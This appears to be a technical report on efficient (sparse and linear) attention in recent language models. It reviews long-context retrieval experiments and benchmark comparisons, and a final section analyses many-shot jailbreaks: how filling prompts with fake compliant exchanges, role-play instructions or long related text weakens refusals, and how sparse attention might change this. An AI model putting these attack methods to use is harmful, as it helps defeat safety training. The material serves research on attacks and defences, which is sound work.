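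MiniMax left no dense layers in M4, which shows that it has become confident in the method. But without a dense version of M3 or M4 for comparison, their release scores can't show how much selection hurts performance. A user's impression that M3 is more forgetful than M2 would be a good reason to run a test, but it isn't evidence about attention because the two models differ in too many other ways.

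### The same weights with selection on and off

Some sparse models can be tested more cleanly by running the same weights twice, once with selection and once with full attention. Training data, training budget, size and post-training are then identical.

In *Lost in a Few Heads*, Zhang and Chen (2026) changed only the attention mechanism in several models. Their main task fills the input with lines that each pair one random identifier with another, and the model must give the partner of a specified identifier. Every line therefore looks much like the correct one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

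| Model | Input length | Selection off | Selection on |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfLLM-V2-8B | 32K | 97.8 | 63.1 |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B | 32K | 100.0 | 82.7 |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B | 64K | 97.1 | 54.1 |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite-Sparse | 64K | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64K | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128K | 98.0 | 100.0 |

MiniCPM4.1-8B, a small Chinese model, answered correctly 97% of the time when it attended to the whole context and 54% of the time when it attended only to selected parts. Nothing else changed, so selection must have caused the drop. The scores for the two smaller models come from five sets of 200 prompts not used to design the experiment, so noise can't explain a gap this large.

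To find the cause, Zhang and Chen then replaced the selector's ranking with the true attention weights, keeping the number of blocks the same. Accuracy at 64,000 tokens rose to 97.5%, so the number of blocks was sufficient, but the selector had selected the wrong ones.

Three of the model's 64 key-value heads caused nearly all of the accuracy loss. Letting only these three attend to the whole input also raised accuracy to 97.5%, while doing the same for the other 61 raised it only to 61.8%. The three heads put weight on the right line whenever they had access to it, but the selector scores an average of 32 neighbouring keys, which often hides the single token that matters. The number of heads that lost the answer varied by model, and in one design, Moonshot's MoBA, it was in the hundreds.

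On the same test, NSA-8B, a small model that other researchers converted to NSA, scored 98.1% when it selected every block and 14.1% with normal selection. DeepSeek's NSA model was trained with selection from the start, so it may not share this weakness. Its perfect score on single needles doesn't rule the weakness out, because single-needle tests can miss faulty heads. Zhang and Chen found none when they searched with a single needle in repetitive filler.

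*SeerAttention-R* (2025) reports that Qwen3-14B lost no accuracy on reasoning problems when an ideal selector chose about 2,000 tokens. Zhang and Chen tested the learned selector that the method uses in practice, and found that accuracy on lookalike identifiers fell from 99.7% to 54.5%.

DeepSeek-V3.2 and LongCat-Flash-Lite-Sparse score tokens one by one, so averaging cannot hide a match, and neither lost accuracy. This result is the best available evidence that DeepSeek's selection works as intended, but it comes from a single task on which both models score near the maximum. Zhang and Chen acknowledge that limit.

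These experiments did not test MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4 or Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. M3 scores each token and selects blocks by their highest token score, which should protect it from this failure. V4's light layers and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next both score pooled keys, as MiniCPM4.1-8B does. V4 pools far fewer tokens at a time and learns how to weight them, so any loss should be smaller, but V4 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next are still the most useful of the three to test.

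Switching selection off has limits as an experiment. DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with selection on for the last 944 billion tokens of pretraining and all of post-training. That training adapted it to selection, so its 98% at 128,000 tokens with selection off may understate what a model that had stayed dense would score. The experiment also can't be fully run on much of what Chinese developers now use. A linear layer has no dense setting, and in V4 one could switch off selection but not pooling.

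### What equal averages can hide

Equal averages do not rule out rare failures, or even frequent ones on a particular kind of task. In Zhang and Chen's tests, selection lowered InfLLM-V2-8B's score on lookalike identifiers by 35 points. On three sets of ordinary factual questions with supporting documents, however, the same model averaged 42.5% with selection and 41.5% without.

*HySparse2* (2026) provides a similar warning about block selection. It compares two models that read the same number of tokens and differ only in whether they select single tokens or blocks of 64. The differences on general benchmarks were small and went both ways. On long inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, token selection was clearly better:

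| Test | Blocks | Single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BBH | 61.9 | 60.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 35.7 | 37.0 |
| NoLiMa | 40.3 | 38.4 |
| RULER-v2 | 49.6 | 56.1 |
| MRCR-v2, two needles | 12.9 | 21.1 |
| GraphWalks (following links in a graph) | 29.4 | 34.9 |

The same change to attention can lower scores on different long-context benchmarks by very different amounts. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) alters the index selection of DeepSeek-V3.2 to save computation. One harsh setting lowered the score by 2.7 points on LongBench, 8.6 on RULER and 29.8 on LongBench v2. A much milder setting lowered the LongBench v2 score by 0.4 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 3.6 to a gain of 2.8. With about 500 questions, the benchmark is too small to rule out a loss of three points, let alone a failure that occurs once in a few hundred attempts.

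Selection can also change which passages influence the answer without changing the average. In *Understanding Sparse Attention Selectivity in Long-Context Foundation Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Ren, Sun and colleagues (2026) inserted three short passages into each prompt: one with the label of the right answer, one with the label of a wrong answer, and one with only filler. They measured how strongly the misleading passage pushed the model towards the wrong answer, both with dense attention and with a selector that discarded some blocks.

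In Qwen3-8B on a lookup task, mild selection reduced the misleading passage's influence, multiplying the odds of the wrong answer by 0.7 relative to dense attention. Discarding three quarters of the blocks multiplied those odds by 2.5. In Llama-3.1-8B on the same task, selection reduced the passage's influence at every setting. Pooled tests across all the models and tasks showed no effect because the increases and decreases cancelled out.

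This experiment also has weaknesses. Ren and colleagues added the selector to dense models without retraining them, so a model trained with its selector, like DeepSeek-V3.2, might behave differently. They also measured the two conditions slightly differently. They changed which passage the sparse model could read, but replaced the passage's text for the dense model.

Ruling out rare failures would take much larger tests than developers usually run. If a dense model misses one fact in 100 and its sparse version misses two, a tester would need about 2,300 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by a standard calculation. The prompts would also have to be hard in the right way, such as by containing hundreds of near-identical records, because easy prompts would not have revealed MiniCPM4.1-8B's failures, no matter how many were used.

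## Long-context scores of Chinese efficient-attention models and their rivals

Matched comparisons cover only a few of the models people use. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude, for example, differ in size, training and much else, so comparing them can show whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro handles long inputs badly, but not how much of any performance gap comes from its attention.

### DeepSeek's tests against Claude and Gemini

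In April 2026 DeepSeek tested V4-Pro alongside Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MRCR, where the model must reproduce one of several similar passages, V4-Pro scored 83.5, Claude 92.9 and Gemini 76.3. The order was the same on CorpusQA, whose questions require figures from a whole collection of documents:

| Model | Date | Input length | Reasoning mode | Tester | CorpusQA |
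|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 1M tokens | Max | DeepSeek | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1M tokens | Max | DeepSeek | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 1M tokens | High | DeepSeek | 53.8 |

DeepSeek had an interest in the outcome, so V4-Pro's loss to Claude is more convincing than its win over Gemini.

*DeepSeek-V4* labels V4-Pro's MRCR score of 83.5 "1M". DeepSeek's chart shows stable retrieval up to 128,000 tokens and a visible decline beyond that. According to Hugging Face's article on *DeepSeek-V4*, the charted score stays above 82 up to 256,000 tokens but is 59 at a million. The 83.5 is therefore probably an average over inputs of many lengths.

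Such an average can hide large differences between input lengths. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) lists OpenAI's results for GPT-5.4 in eight ranges of input length. The model scored 97.3 on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 36.6 on inputs of 512,000 to a million, and the eight scores average 79.5.

| Model | Date | Input length | Reasoning mode | Tester | MRCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | Up to 1M, probably averaged | Max | DeepSeek | 92.9 |
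| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | Up to 1M, probably averaged | Max | DeepSeek | 83.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | Up to 1M, probably averaged | High | DeepSeek | 76.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1M | Max | Anthropic | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1M | Max | DeepSeek | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 512K–1M | Extra high | OpenAI | 36.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 1M | Not stated | Google | 26.3 |

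The last four rows come from four different testers, so they support only a rough ranking. All four models do much worse near a million tokens than on shorter inputs. GPT-5.4's score fell by more than half from the 128,000–256,000 token range to the longest range, while V4-Pro's fell by a little over a quarter from 256,000 tokens to a million.

Dense models also decline with length, so a decline alone is not a sign of efficient attention. V4's design may still contribute to its decline. V4-Pro's light layers read about 3% of their pooled entries at 128,000 tokens but only 0.4% at a million, so the indexer must be much more selective.

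Blurring is a less likely cause. V4 pools a passage in the same way whether the rest of the input is 10,000 tokens or a million, so blurring alone should lower scores at both lengths. MRCR gives credit for how closely the reply matches the original passage, and V4-Pro scored above 82 at 256,000 tokens, so its pooled entries must retain enough detail to reproduce long passages nearly word for word. However, MRCR's poems and stories are fairly predictable, and a less predictable string, such as a serial number, might not survive pooling as well.

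### How much reasoning helps

DeepSeek also ran both tests with V4's reasoning turned off, so the model had to start its answer immediately. All the scores below are DeepSeek's own, from April 2026, on the same million-token versions of the tests.

| Test | Model | No reasoning | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR | V4-Pro | 44.7 | 83.3 | 83.5 |
| MRCR | V4-Flash | 37.5 | 76.9 | 78.7 |
| CorpusQA | V4-Pro | 35.6 | 56.5 | 62.0 |
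| CorpusQA | V4-Flash | 15.5 | 59.3 | 60.5 |

Without reasoning, V4-Pro fell 55.3 points short of a perfect MRCR score. High reasoning recovered 38.6 of those points, or about 70%. In the recovered cases, the model had at first failed to find the passage or had picked the wrong one. It could not have lost the passage permanently, because it later reproduced it from the same cache.

Rereading could explain the recovery. A model asked for the third poem about tapirs can write down how each one begins, count them, and then copy the third. The indexers also run again for each token the model writes, so they may select an entry they missed earlier.

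But reasoning both triggers new selections and helps with the counting, which a dense model would have to do too. DeepSeek didn't publish scores for a dense model with reasoning on and off, and if such a model also gained 40 points, the gain would be weak evidence about sparse attention. CorpusQA is even less informative here, because its questions involve arithmetic, which models do better when they can write out the steps.

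Going from high to maximum reasoning raised V4-Pro's MRCR score by only 0.2 points, so the remaining errors seem harder to fix. The indexers may keep missing the same passages, or the model may find all the similar passages and still choose the wrong one.

Reasoning should help less with details that a recurrent state has overwritten. Kimi K3 would be a natural model for testing this, but according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, a copy of its model card, users can only lower K3's reasoning effort, not turn reasoning off.

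Changing V4's reasoning mode affects retrieval more than switching from V4 to any rival in DeepSeek's comparison. If developers turn reasoning off to save money, V4 retrieves far less reliably than its headline score would lead them to expect.

### Newer models

The best independent comparison of newer models comes from AA-LCR, Artificial Analysis' test on sets of real documents. Moonshot's model card for K3 cites these results:

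| Model | Attention | Date | Reasoning mode | Tester | AA-LCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Linear hybrid | July 2026 | Max | Artificial Analysis | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Undisclosed | July 2026 | Extra high | Artificial Analysis | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Undisclosed | July 2026 | Max | Artificial Analysis | 73.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Sparse | July 2026 | Max | Artificial Analysis | 71.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Undisclosed | July 2026 | Max, with fallback | Artificial Analysis | 70.0 |
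| Claude Opus 4.8 | Undisclosed | July 2026 | Max | Artificial Analysis | 67.7 |

The test has 100 questions, so K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is only three or four questions and could easily be due to chance. Both Chinese models still keep up with the closed ones. At K3's launch, Kimi acknowledged that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. If K3's linear layers seriously damaged its memory, it should have trailed them by even more on long documents, but it scored slightly higher than both.

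As of November 2026, K3 also has the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, at 88.7. StepFun's Step 5 Preview follows with 88.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 86.3. No current Claude, GPT or Gemini model is in the top three.

Another test by the same company puts the closed models ahead. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* uses questions about long, fragmented medical records. A response passes only if it is complete and contradicts nothing in the record. These are the leading scores from November 2026, all with maximum reasoning:

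| Measure | Highest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | Claude Fable 5.2, 43.9 | GPT-6 Astra, 41.7 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 41.7 |
| Completeness | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 64.8 | Claude Opus 5.5, 63.3 | Claude Fable 5.1, 61.1 |
| Accuracy | GPT-6.2 Sol, 98.9 | GPT-6.1 Terra, 98.3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 96.7 |

Omission is a much bigger problem here than invention or confusion. GPT-6.2 Sol almost never contradicted the record, but its pass rate isn't among the top three. If accuracy is the share of responses without a contradiction, at least 57% of its responses were accurate but incomplete. In some of these, the model may have found the missing information but left it out as not worth reporting.

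Neither test provides much evidence about inputs longer than 100,000 tokens, where efficient attention saves the most and V4's scores begin to decline. Uzar (2026), of the independent testing site Context Arena, reported in June that Claude Opus 4.8 came second on a version of MRCR with eight similar passages, but that ranking also covers only lengths up to 128,000 tokens. The 98.5% that AnotherWrapper lists for Muse Spark 1.3 suggests that, at greater lengths, the best closed models now score well above the April results.

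K3 has a million-token context window, but *Kimi K3 Long-Context Evaluation* (Laurent, 2026) found no published MRCR, RULER, LongBench or needle score for it as of September. The closest published result was on BrowseComp, a test of web research. K3 scored 90.4 with the full million-token window and 91.2 when software condensed the history after 300,000 tokens. Keeping the whole history did not improve the score, though a web agent can also search again for information it has lost.

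Design changes make it risky to apply an older model's scores to a newer model from the same developer. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, one layer in the second half of that model's network selects a pool of candidate entries, and later indexers choose only from that pool. If an entry is left out, none of those later layers can use it, at least for the current token, so a single miss could matter more than in V4.

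MiniMax's M4 predicts which blocks a layer will need so that it can load them from solid-state drives without delay. A wrong prediction could leave out a relevant block. MiniMax describes M4 as the leading Chinese and open-source model on most of the tasks the company observed. The tasks it names include coding, finance and computer use, but not retrieval from long documents.

Qwen3.8 and GLM-5.3 are also hard to place. Moonshot's comparison includes no Qwen model and uses GLM-5.2 instead of GLM-5.3. Neither model is in the top three on AA-LCR v1.1, but third place scored 86.3, so a model could rank lower and still be very good.

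### Dense open-weight rivals

Open-weight rivals are more useful for this purpose because their attention design is public. Wizwand, a site that collects results from papers, has scores from around the turn of 2026 that allow three comparisons with DeepSeek-V3.2, though input lengths may differ between papers.

| Test | Date | Mode | Dense rival | DeepSeek-V3.2 (sparse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR | January 2026 | Reasoning | Kimi K2 Thinking, 44.2 | 55.5 |
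| MRCR | December 2025 | Chat | GLM-4.6, 42.1 | 37.1 |
| AA-LCR | January 2026 | No reasoning | Qwen3-235B, 31.2 | 32.0 |

The sparse model clearly beat Kimi in Wizwand's *Long Context on MRCR*, lost to GLM by five points in Wizwand's *Long Context Understanding on MRCR*, and roughly tied with Qwen in Wizwand's *Long Context Reasoning on AA-LCR*. Selection clearly does not cause a large loss in long-context performance, but the results are too mixed to show a smaller one. All four models are now old, and recent dense models of comparable strength are scarce because leading Chinese developers have moved to efficient attention.

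The second of these lists gives 46.6 for V3.1, the dense model from which DeepSeek built V3.2, and 37.1 for V3.2 itself. This gap doesn't show that selection lowered the score, because the V3.1 score was added three months later and probably comes from a different paper with different settings. Gemini 3 Pro appears in both MRCR lists, with 89.7 in one and 75.3 in the other, so settings alone can change a score by more than the gap between V3.1 and V3.2.

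DeepSeek's V4-Flash base model scores higher on LongBench v2 than its V3.2 base model, even though V4-Flash is smaller and has a more aggressive design that pools tokens as well as selecting them. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists 40.2 for V3.2, 44.7 for V4-Flash and 51.5 for V4-Pro. Better training data or other changes to the model may have outweighed any harm from pooling.

### Why the gaps can't be attributed to attention

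Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rarely disclose how attention works in their commercial models, so Claude, GPT and Gemini can't be assumed to use dense attention. All three offer context windows of about a million tokens, so their developers face the same costs that led DeepSeek and Moonshot to change their designs. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b alternates dense and sliding-window layers, and Google's open-weight Gemma models also mix the two.

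Outsiders can't tell whether Claude Opus 4.6 uses dense or sparse attention, so its 9.4-point lead over V4-Pro on MRCR in DeepSeek's results doesn't establish that efficient attention worsens long-context performance. The lead is consistent with that explanation if Opus 4.6 is dense, but if it uses sparse attention, the lead shows that a sparse model can do better than V4-Pro.

Training can also produce large differences in score between models from the same developer. *Long Context Benchmarks* reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5 on MRCR at a million tokens, and that Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.8 five months later. Training aimed at long inputs could plausibly account for much of the gain, though Anthropic may also have changed the attention design. Laurent reports that Moonshot trained K3 on synthetic tasks that a model can solve only by using information scattered across a million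 tokens. A dense model with the same training might have done as well or better.

Model size also affects scores, though not consistently. On CorpusQA, V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) led V4-Flash (284 billion) by 20 points with reasoning off but trailed it by 2.8 points at high reasoning. The AA-LCR table also mixes sizes. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, while SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* puts GLM-5.2 in the 744-billion class.

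Reasoning modes are hard to compare across companies because Google's "high" and Anthropic's "max" may use different amounts of computation. V4-Pro's 39-point swing on MRCR shows how much this could affect scores. Testers also report different scores for the same model. For GPT-5.2 on MRCR with eight similar passages, OpenAI reported 77.0 for inputs of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens and an aggregate of 70.0 at 256,000, while Context Arena reported 63.9. Kimi K3's AA-LCR score rose from 74.7 in July to 88.7 in November, probably because the test or its grading changed. That 14-point difference is twice the gap between first and last place in the July table.

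Some testing problems come from the service that runs the model. DeepSeek left GPT-5.4 out of its million-token tests because OpenAI's service failed to answer a large portion of the queries. It also left some results for Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 blank because their services were too busy. K2.6 might have been the most useful rival because it belongs to the dense K2 family. Counting failed requests as wrong answers could have made a model's recall seem worse than it was.

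Claude Fable 5's score may not be entirely its own, because its "fallback" setting can send a request to another model. DeepSeek lowers the precision of V4's index scores to speed up selection, and reports that this preserves 99.7% of the entries the indexer would otherwise pick. That loss is small, but a company hosting the open weights could choose cheaper settings that lose more.

### Do efficient and dense models fail on the same questions?

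None of these comparisons includes item-by-item results, so they don't show whether efficient and dense models fail on the same questions. On AA-LCR in July, for example, K3 missed about 25 questions out of 100 and GLM-5.2 missed about 29. They could have missed anywhere from zero to about 25 of the same questions. If their errors were independent, they would have shared about seven.

How much two models' errors overlap matters to anyone who uses one to check the other. GLM-5.2 would have correctly answered about 18 of the 25 questions K3 missed if their errors were independent, and none if their errors overlapped completely.

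If a model's average score is much lower with sparse attention than with full attention, many of its errors must occur only with sparse attention. In Zhang and Chen's experiment with lookalike identifiers, MiniCPM4.1-8B scored 43 points lower with sparse attention at 64,000 tokens, so on at least 43% of the prompts it succeeded with full attention and failed with sparse attention. This result comes from one small model.

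For the large models, a tester could run V3.2, K3 and a dense open-weight model on the same questions and record every answer. Some errors will overlap because most models fail hard questions, whatever type of attention they use. The tester could therefore compare how many errors each pair of models shares. If two dense models shared many more errors than either did with a sparse model of similar overall accuracy, that would suggest that sparse attention's selection step causes failures of its own.

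## Many-shot jailbreaks and the effect of length on refusal

A retrieval error usually hurts the user, who wanted the model to use the whole input. The attacker in a many-shot jailbreak also wants the model to use the whole input, so a model that loses part of a long input might be harder to attack. That depends on how the attack works, which researchers have only partly established.

### The 2024 finding

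*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) filled prompts with invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful requests, and ended each prompt with a new harmful request. According to Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, also titled *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), context windows had grown from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million in some models, enough for hundreds of such exchanges.

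The attack worked on all five models in the main comparison: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. On several tasks, it never worked on Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256. On requests about subjects such as weapons and disinformation, Claude 2.0's rate of harmful answers was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens.

The success of the attack followed a power law in the number of examples $n$:

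$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\right] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K .$$

The left side is large when a harmful answer is unlikely and falls towards zero as that answer becomes certain. $C$ sets how hard the attack is with few examples, $\alpha$ sets how quickly further examples help, and $K$ is a floor that the left side can't go below, however many examples are added. By measuring probabilities instead of counting successes, a tester can see the attack getting stronger while it still fails nearly every time.

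An invented example shows why the two constants have such different effects. In it, $\alpha$ is 0.5, $K$ is 0, and safety training doubles $C$ from 8 to 16.

| Examples | Chance of a harmful answer, $C = 8$ | Chance of a harmful answer, $C = 16$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 16 | 14% | 2% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% |

After the training, an attacker can still get back to a 61% success rate by using four times as many examples, and 1,024 examples of 200 tokens each take up only a fifth of a million-token window. The training looks very effective when tested with only one example.

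This is roughly what Anil and colleagues found. Ordinary safety training, whether by imitating good answers or by reinforcement learning, raised $C$ but barely changed $\alpha$. Training against the attack itself, by teaching the model to respond harmlessly to prompts with up to ten harmful examples, had the same effect. Adding written warnings to the prompt worked better. With 205 examples, the attack succeeded 61% of the time on requests involving deception. Putting warnings before and after the prompt reduced this to 2%, while putting examples of refusals in front of it reduced it only to 54%.

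Anil and colleagues suspected that the attack was in-context learning applied to harmful examples. Harmless tasks, such as answering trivia and logic questions, followed power laws of the same form as the attack. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from examples and tended to need fewer of them for the attack to succeed. If the attack and ordinary in-context learning use the same circuits, a developer can't easily remove the weakness without also removing a useful skill.

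Those models are long obsolete, and nobody seems to have published many-shot results for the leading models of 2026. The most recent scores here are for models from 2023 to early 2025. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured many-shot success rates of 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Llama-3.1-8B, 22.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and 12.5% on Mistral-7B, using 80 harmful tasks from the HarmBench benchmark.

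*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) covers newer models but looks at universal jailbreaks in general, meaning single attacks that work on many requests. It reports such attacks for two models. Attacks found by random search mostly worked in only one of five areas of serious misuse, while expert-guided combinations more often worked in three or more. These results don't show how the models would respond to several hundred examples. Commercial services may also screen prompts with separate software, so an attack's failure there doesn't prove that the model resisted it.

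### Long inputs without harmful examples

Adding examples also makes a prompt longer, and the length itself may account for some of the attack's success. To separate the two effects, *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) filled the 128,000-token windows of Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. Each prompt ended with one of 50 clearly harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The attacks' success depended mainly on the length of the input, regardless of the number of examples, and rose sharply near the limit of the window.

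The content of the examples mattered little. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. Meaningless filler text also weakened the Llama 3.1 models' refusals, and so did repeating a single harmless exchange many times.

These results don't establish that length alone breaks refusal, because most of the prompts opened with an instruction to play a role without the usual restraint. With a neutral instruction, the models mostly kept refusing until the input was close to its maximum length, where models often work badly anyway. The attacks' success rate also didn't rise steadily with length. With the role-play instruction, it peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the limit.

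Shah and colleagues combined a harmful request with a long, harmless text on the same subject, such as an encyclopedia-style passage. They used no harmful examples either. The table gives the percentage of the 80 HarmBench tasks that each model carried out.

| Model | Request alone | With long benign text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23 | 29 |
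| Mistral-7B | 58 | 54.5 |

Mistral refused less often as the text got longer, but it also completed slightly fewer tasks. A long input can therefore weaken both a model's refusals and its competence, and an attacker benefits only if the refusals weaken before the competence does.

With 20,000 tokens of text, requests at the beginning succeeded more often than requests at the end, so a developer might gain some safety by placing the user's request last. When the request was in the middle, Qwen2.5 refused least but also did the least harm, apparently because it often lost track of the task. In early experiments with agents, OpenAI's o3 refused a harmful task when asked directly but was more likely to comply when the same task appeared in a long record of earlier steps.

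The two studies got different results with irrelevant filler. Shah and colleagues found that random web code had much less effect on Llama-3.1-8B than text related to the request, whereas meaningless text worked well for Kim and colleagues. The role-play instruction may explain the difference, since it already pushed the model to comply. Length may also explain it, because Kim and colleagues tested prompts up to the limit of the context window. Neither study tested a model with sparse or linear attention.

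### Why attention might matter

The case for expecting efficient attention to change the attack has three premises:

1. A many-shot jailbreak works through in-context learning.
2. In-context learning requires access to the examples.
3. Efficient attention changes that access.

If all three hold, efficient attention should change how well the attack works. This argument doesn't establish the size of the change, or even whether the attack would work better or worse, since the model also needs access to whatever makes it refuse.

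The results with harmless and meaningless text count against the first premise. If the model were learning from the examples that it should answer harmful requests, harmless examples should work less well. Harmless examples may instead teach it that the assistant always answers, and Kim and colleagues suggest something similar. But this can't explain the results with meaningless prose, which contains no answers to imitate.

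Length alone can't explain the effect either. In the 2024 experiments, examples about discrimination alone did not get models to comply with requests about deception, while a mixture of examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples about deception. Both sets of prompts were long, so the content must have made the difference. Kim and colleagues saw no such benefit from variety, and suggest that their examples, which came from public datasets, may have been less novel to the models.

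They also tested Llama-3.1-8B before instruction tuning and found that harmful examples were more effective than harmless ones, as in-context learning would predict. After tuning, the model was more resistant to harmful examples but less resistant to harmless ones. The most natural reading is that the model learns a pattern from the examples, while long inputs separately weaken its trained refusals. Safety training seems to have partly suppressed the pattern learning without fixing the weakened refusals. The first premise is therefore true of only part of the effect, and the rest of the argument applies only to that part.

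### How much access does learning need?

The second premise is clearly true in one sense, because a model can't learn from text that never influences it. But the model may need far less than direct access to every example.

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, studied the effect of adding examples to the prompt on harmless classification tasks. In one, Banking-77, the model sorts bank customers' questions into 77 categories after reading labelled examples. Over five such tasks, increasing the number of examples from 10 to 1,000 raised the accuracy of a Llama 2 model with an 80,000-token window by an average of 36.8 points.

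Bertsch and colleagues then restricted attention while the model read the examples. Each block of examples could attend only to itself, the two blocks before it and the first block in the prompt, while the final question could attend to everything. The model kept 95% of its full performance on Banking-77 with blocks of 50 examples, but performance was close to zero with blocks of fewer than ten. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from looking up relevant examples when answering, rather than from combining the examples beforehand.

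Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention*, took away more of the links between blocks. These are average accuracies for Llama-2-7B on five classification tasks, with 30,000 tokens of examples in blocks of 50:

| What each block of examples could read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything before it | 84% |
| First block, two previous blocks, itself | 82% |
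| First block, itself | 27% |
| Itself only | 9% |

The final question could again attend to all the examples, but this didn't help when the blocks had been too isolated from one another, so dense attention at the end doesn't make up for poor processing earlier.

However, the model didn't need most of the examples when it processed the final question. Xiao and colleagues gave it access to only 30% of them at that stage, in blocks that a simple word-matching method had picked as relevant. With 90,000 tokens of examples to pick from, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 90%, against 91% when it used them all. That 30% still amounted to several hundred examples, many more than a sparse layer with a budget of 2,048 tokens could read in full. Fewer examples can be enough if they are well chosen. On Banking-77, Bertsch and colleagues found that picking examples by relevance added 51.5 points when the prompt had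 room for one example and only 4.9 points when it had room for 1,500.

All of these experiments added sparse attention to dense models without retraining them, and none involved harmful requests. Still, they suggest that cutting access by two thirds can leave in-context learning almost intact, but cutting the wrong links can destroy it.

### Ten examples out of 256

Suppose an attack contains 256 examples of 200 tokens each, or 51,200 tokens in total. In a layer that keeps the top 2,048 tokens, each token being processed can attend to 4% of the attack. That could be about ten whole examples, eight tokens from each of the 256, or anything in between.

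If the other examples vanished, the attack would become much weaker. With the invented constants from earlier ($C = 8$, $\alpha = 0.5$), the chance of a harmful answer would fall from 61% with 256 examples to 8% with ten. The actual protection is likely to be much smaller, for several reasons.

The examples in a many-shot jailbreak are redundant because each one shows an assistant complying. Almost any ten will demonstrate this, whereas sorting a customer's question into one of 77 categories requires the right few examples. A good indexer will also tend to choose the examples closest to the new request. The limit applies separately to each token in each layer, so the model as a whole can read far more than ten examples.

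Earlier tokens may also encode the pattern. When the model processes the 200th example, that example's tokens attend to some of the previous 199, so their keys and values contain information from those examples. Attending to ten examples selected from a long series is therefore not equivalent to seeing only ten examples.

The block experiments qualify this last point but don't refute it. Bertsch and colleagues found that examples gain little from reading distant examples, which suggests that long-range absorption isn't why large numbers of examples help. But with blocks of 50, an example could still read up to 199 others, most of a 256-example attack, so absorption over that distance remains possible.

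However, the near-zero scores with blocks of fewer than ten examples suggest that the pattern may not form when too few examples can attend to each other, and a limit of ten examples' worth of text per token is not much higher. But DeepSeek's models are trained with their limit in place and can choose individual tokens from anywhere in the input, so they could have adapted to it.

Selection could affect the benign-length effect differently. Shah and colleagues suspect that related text draws attention away from the harmful request, which leaves the model in a situation its safety training didn't cover. An indexer would discard unrelated filler, which might return some attention to the request. But it tends to keep text on the same subject as the request, and that was the filler that weakened refusal.

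Sparse attention can also affect defences against the attack. The warnings that cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% were placed at both the beginning and end of the prompt. In a sparse model, the warning at the end would probably survive, because DeepSeek-V4 and MiniMax-M3 always attend to the most recent text. The one at the beginning would have to compete with the examples for selection, except for whatever fits in the first block. If a layer drops the warning and keeps ten harmful examples, selection makes the attack easier.

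### What a recurrent state accumulates

A linear layer can't look back at individual examples, but a many-shot jailbreak may not require it to. The attack relies on the pattern that hundreds of examples share, which a fixed-size memory is well suited to storing.

Suppose each of 256 examples writes a value with two equally strong parts, a shared "comply" part and the example's own content, which points in a random direction. Each key also has a shared part, which marks a harmful request, and a part specific to the example. Under the simplest rule, which adds every example to the state, a query that matches the shared part of the keys returns "comply" at 256 times the strength of a single example. The random contents mostly cancel, adding up to only about $\sqrt{256} = 16$ times the strength of one, so "comply" is about 16 times as strong as the noise.

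If the query matches the key of one example, the layer returns that example's content at strength 1. It also returns the contents of the other 255 at half strength each, which add up to noise of about 8. With that much noise, the layer can't recover any single example, even though it has thoroughly learned the lesson they share.

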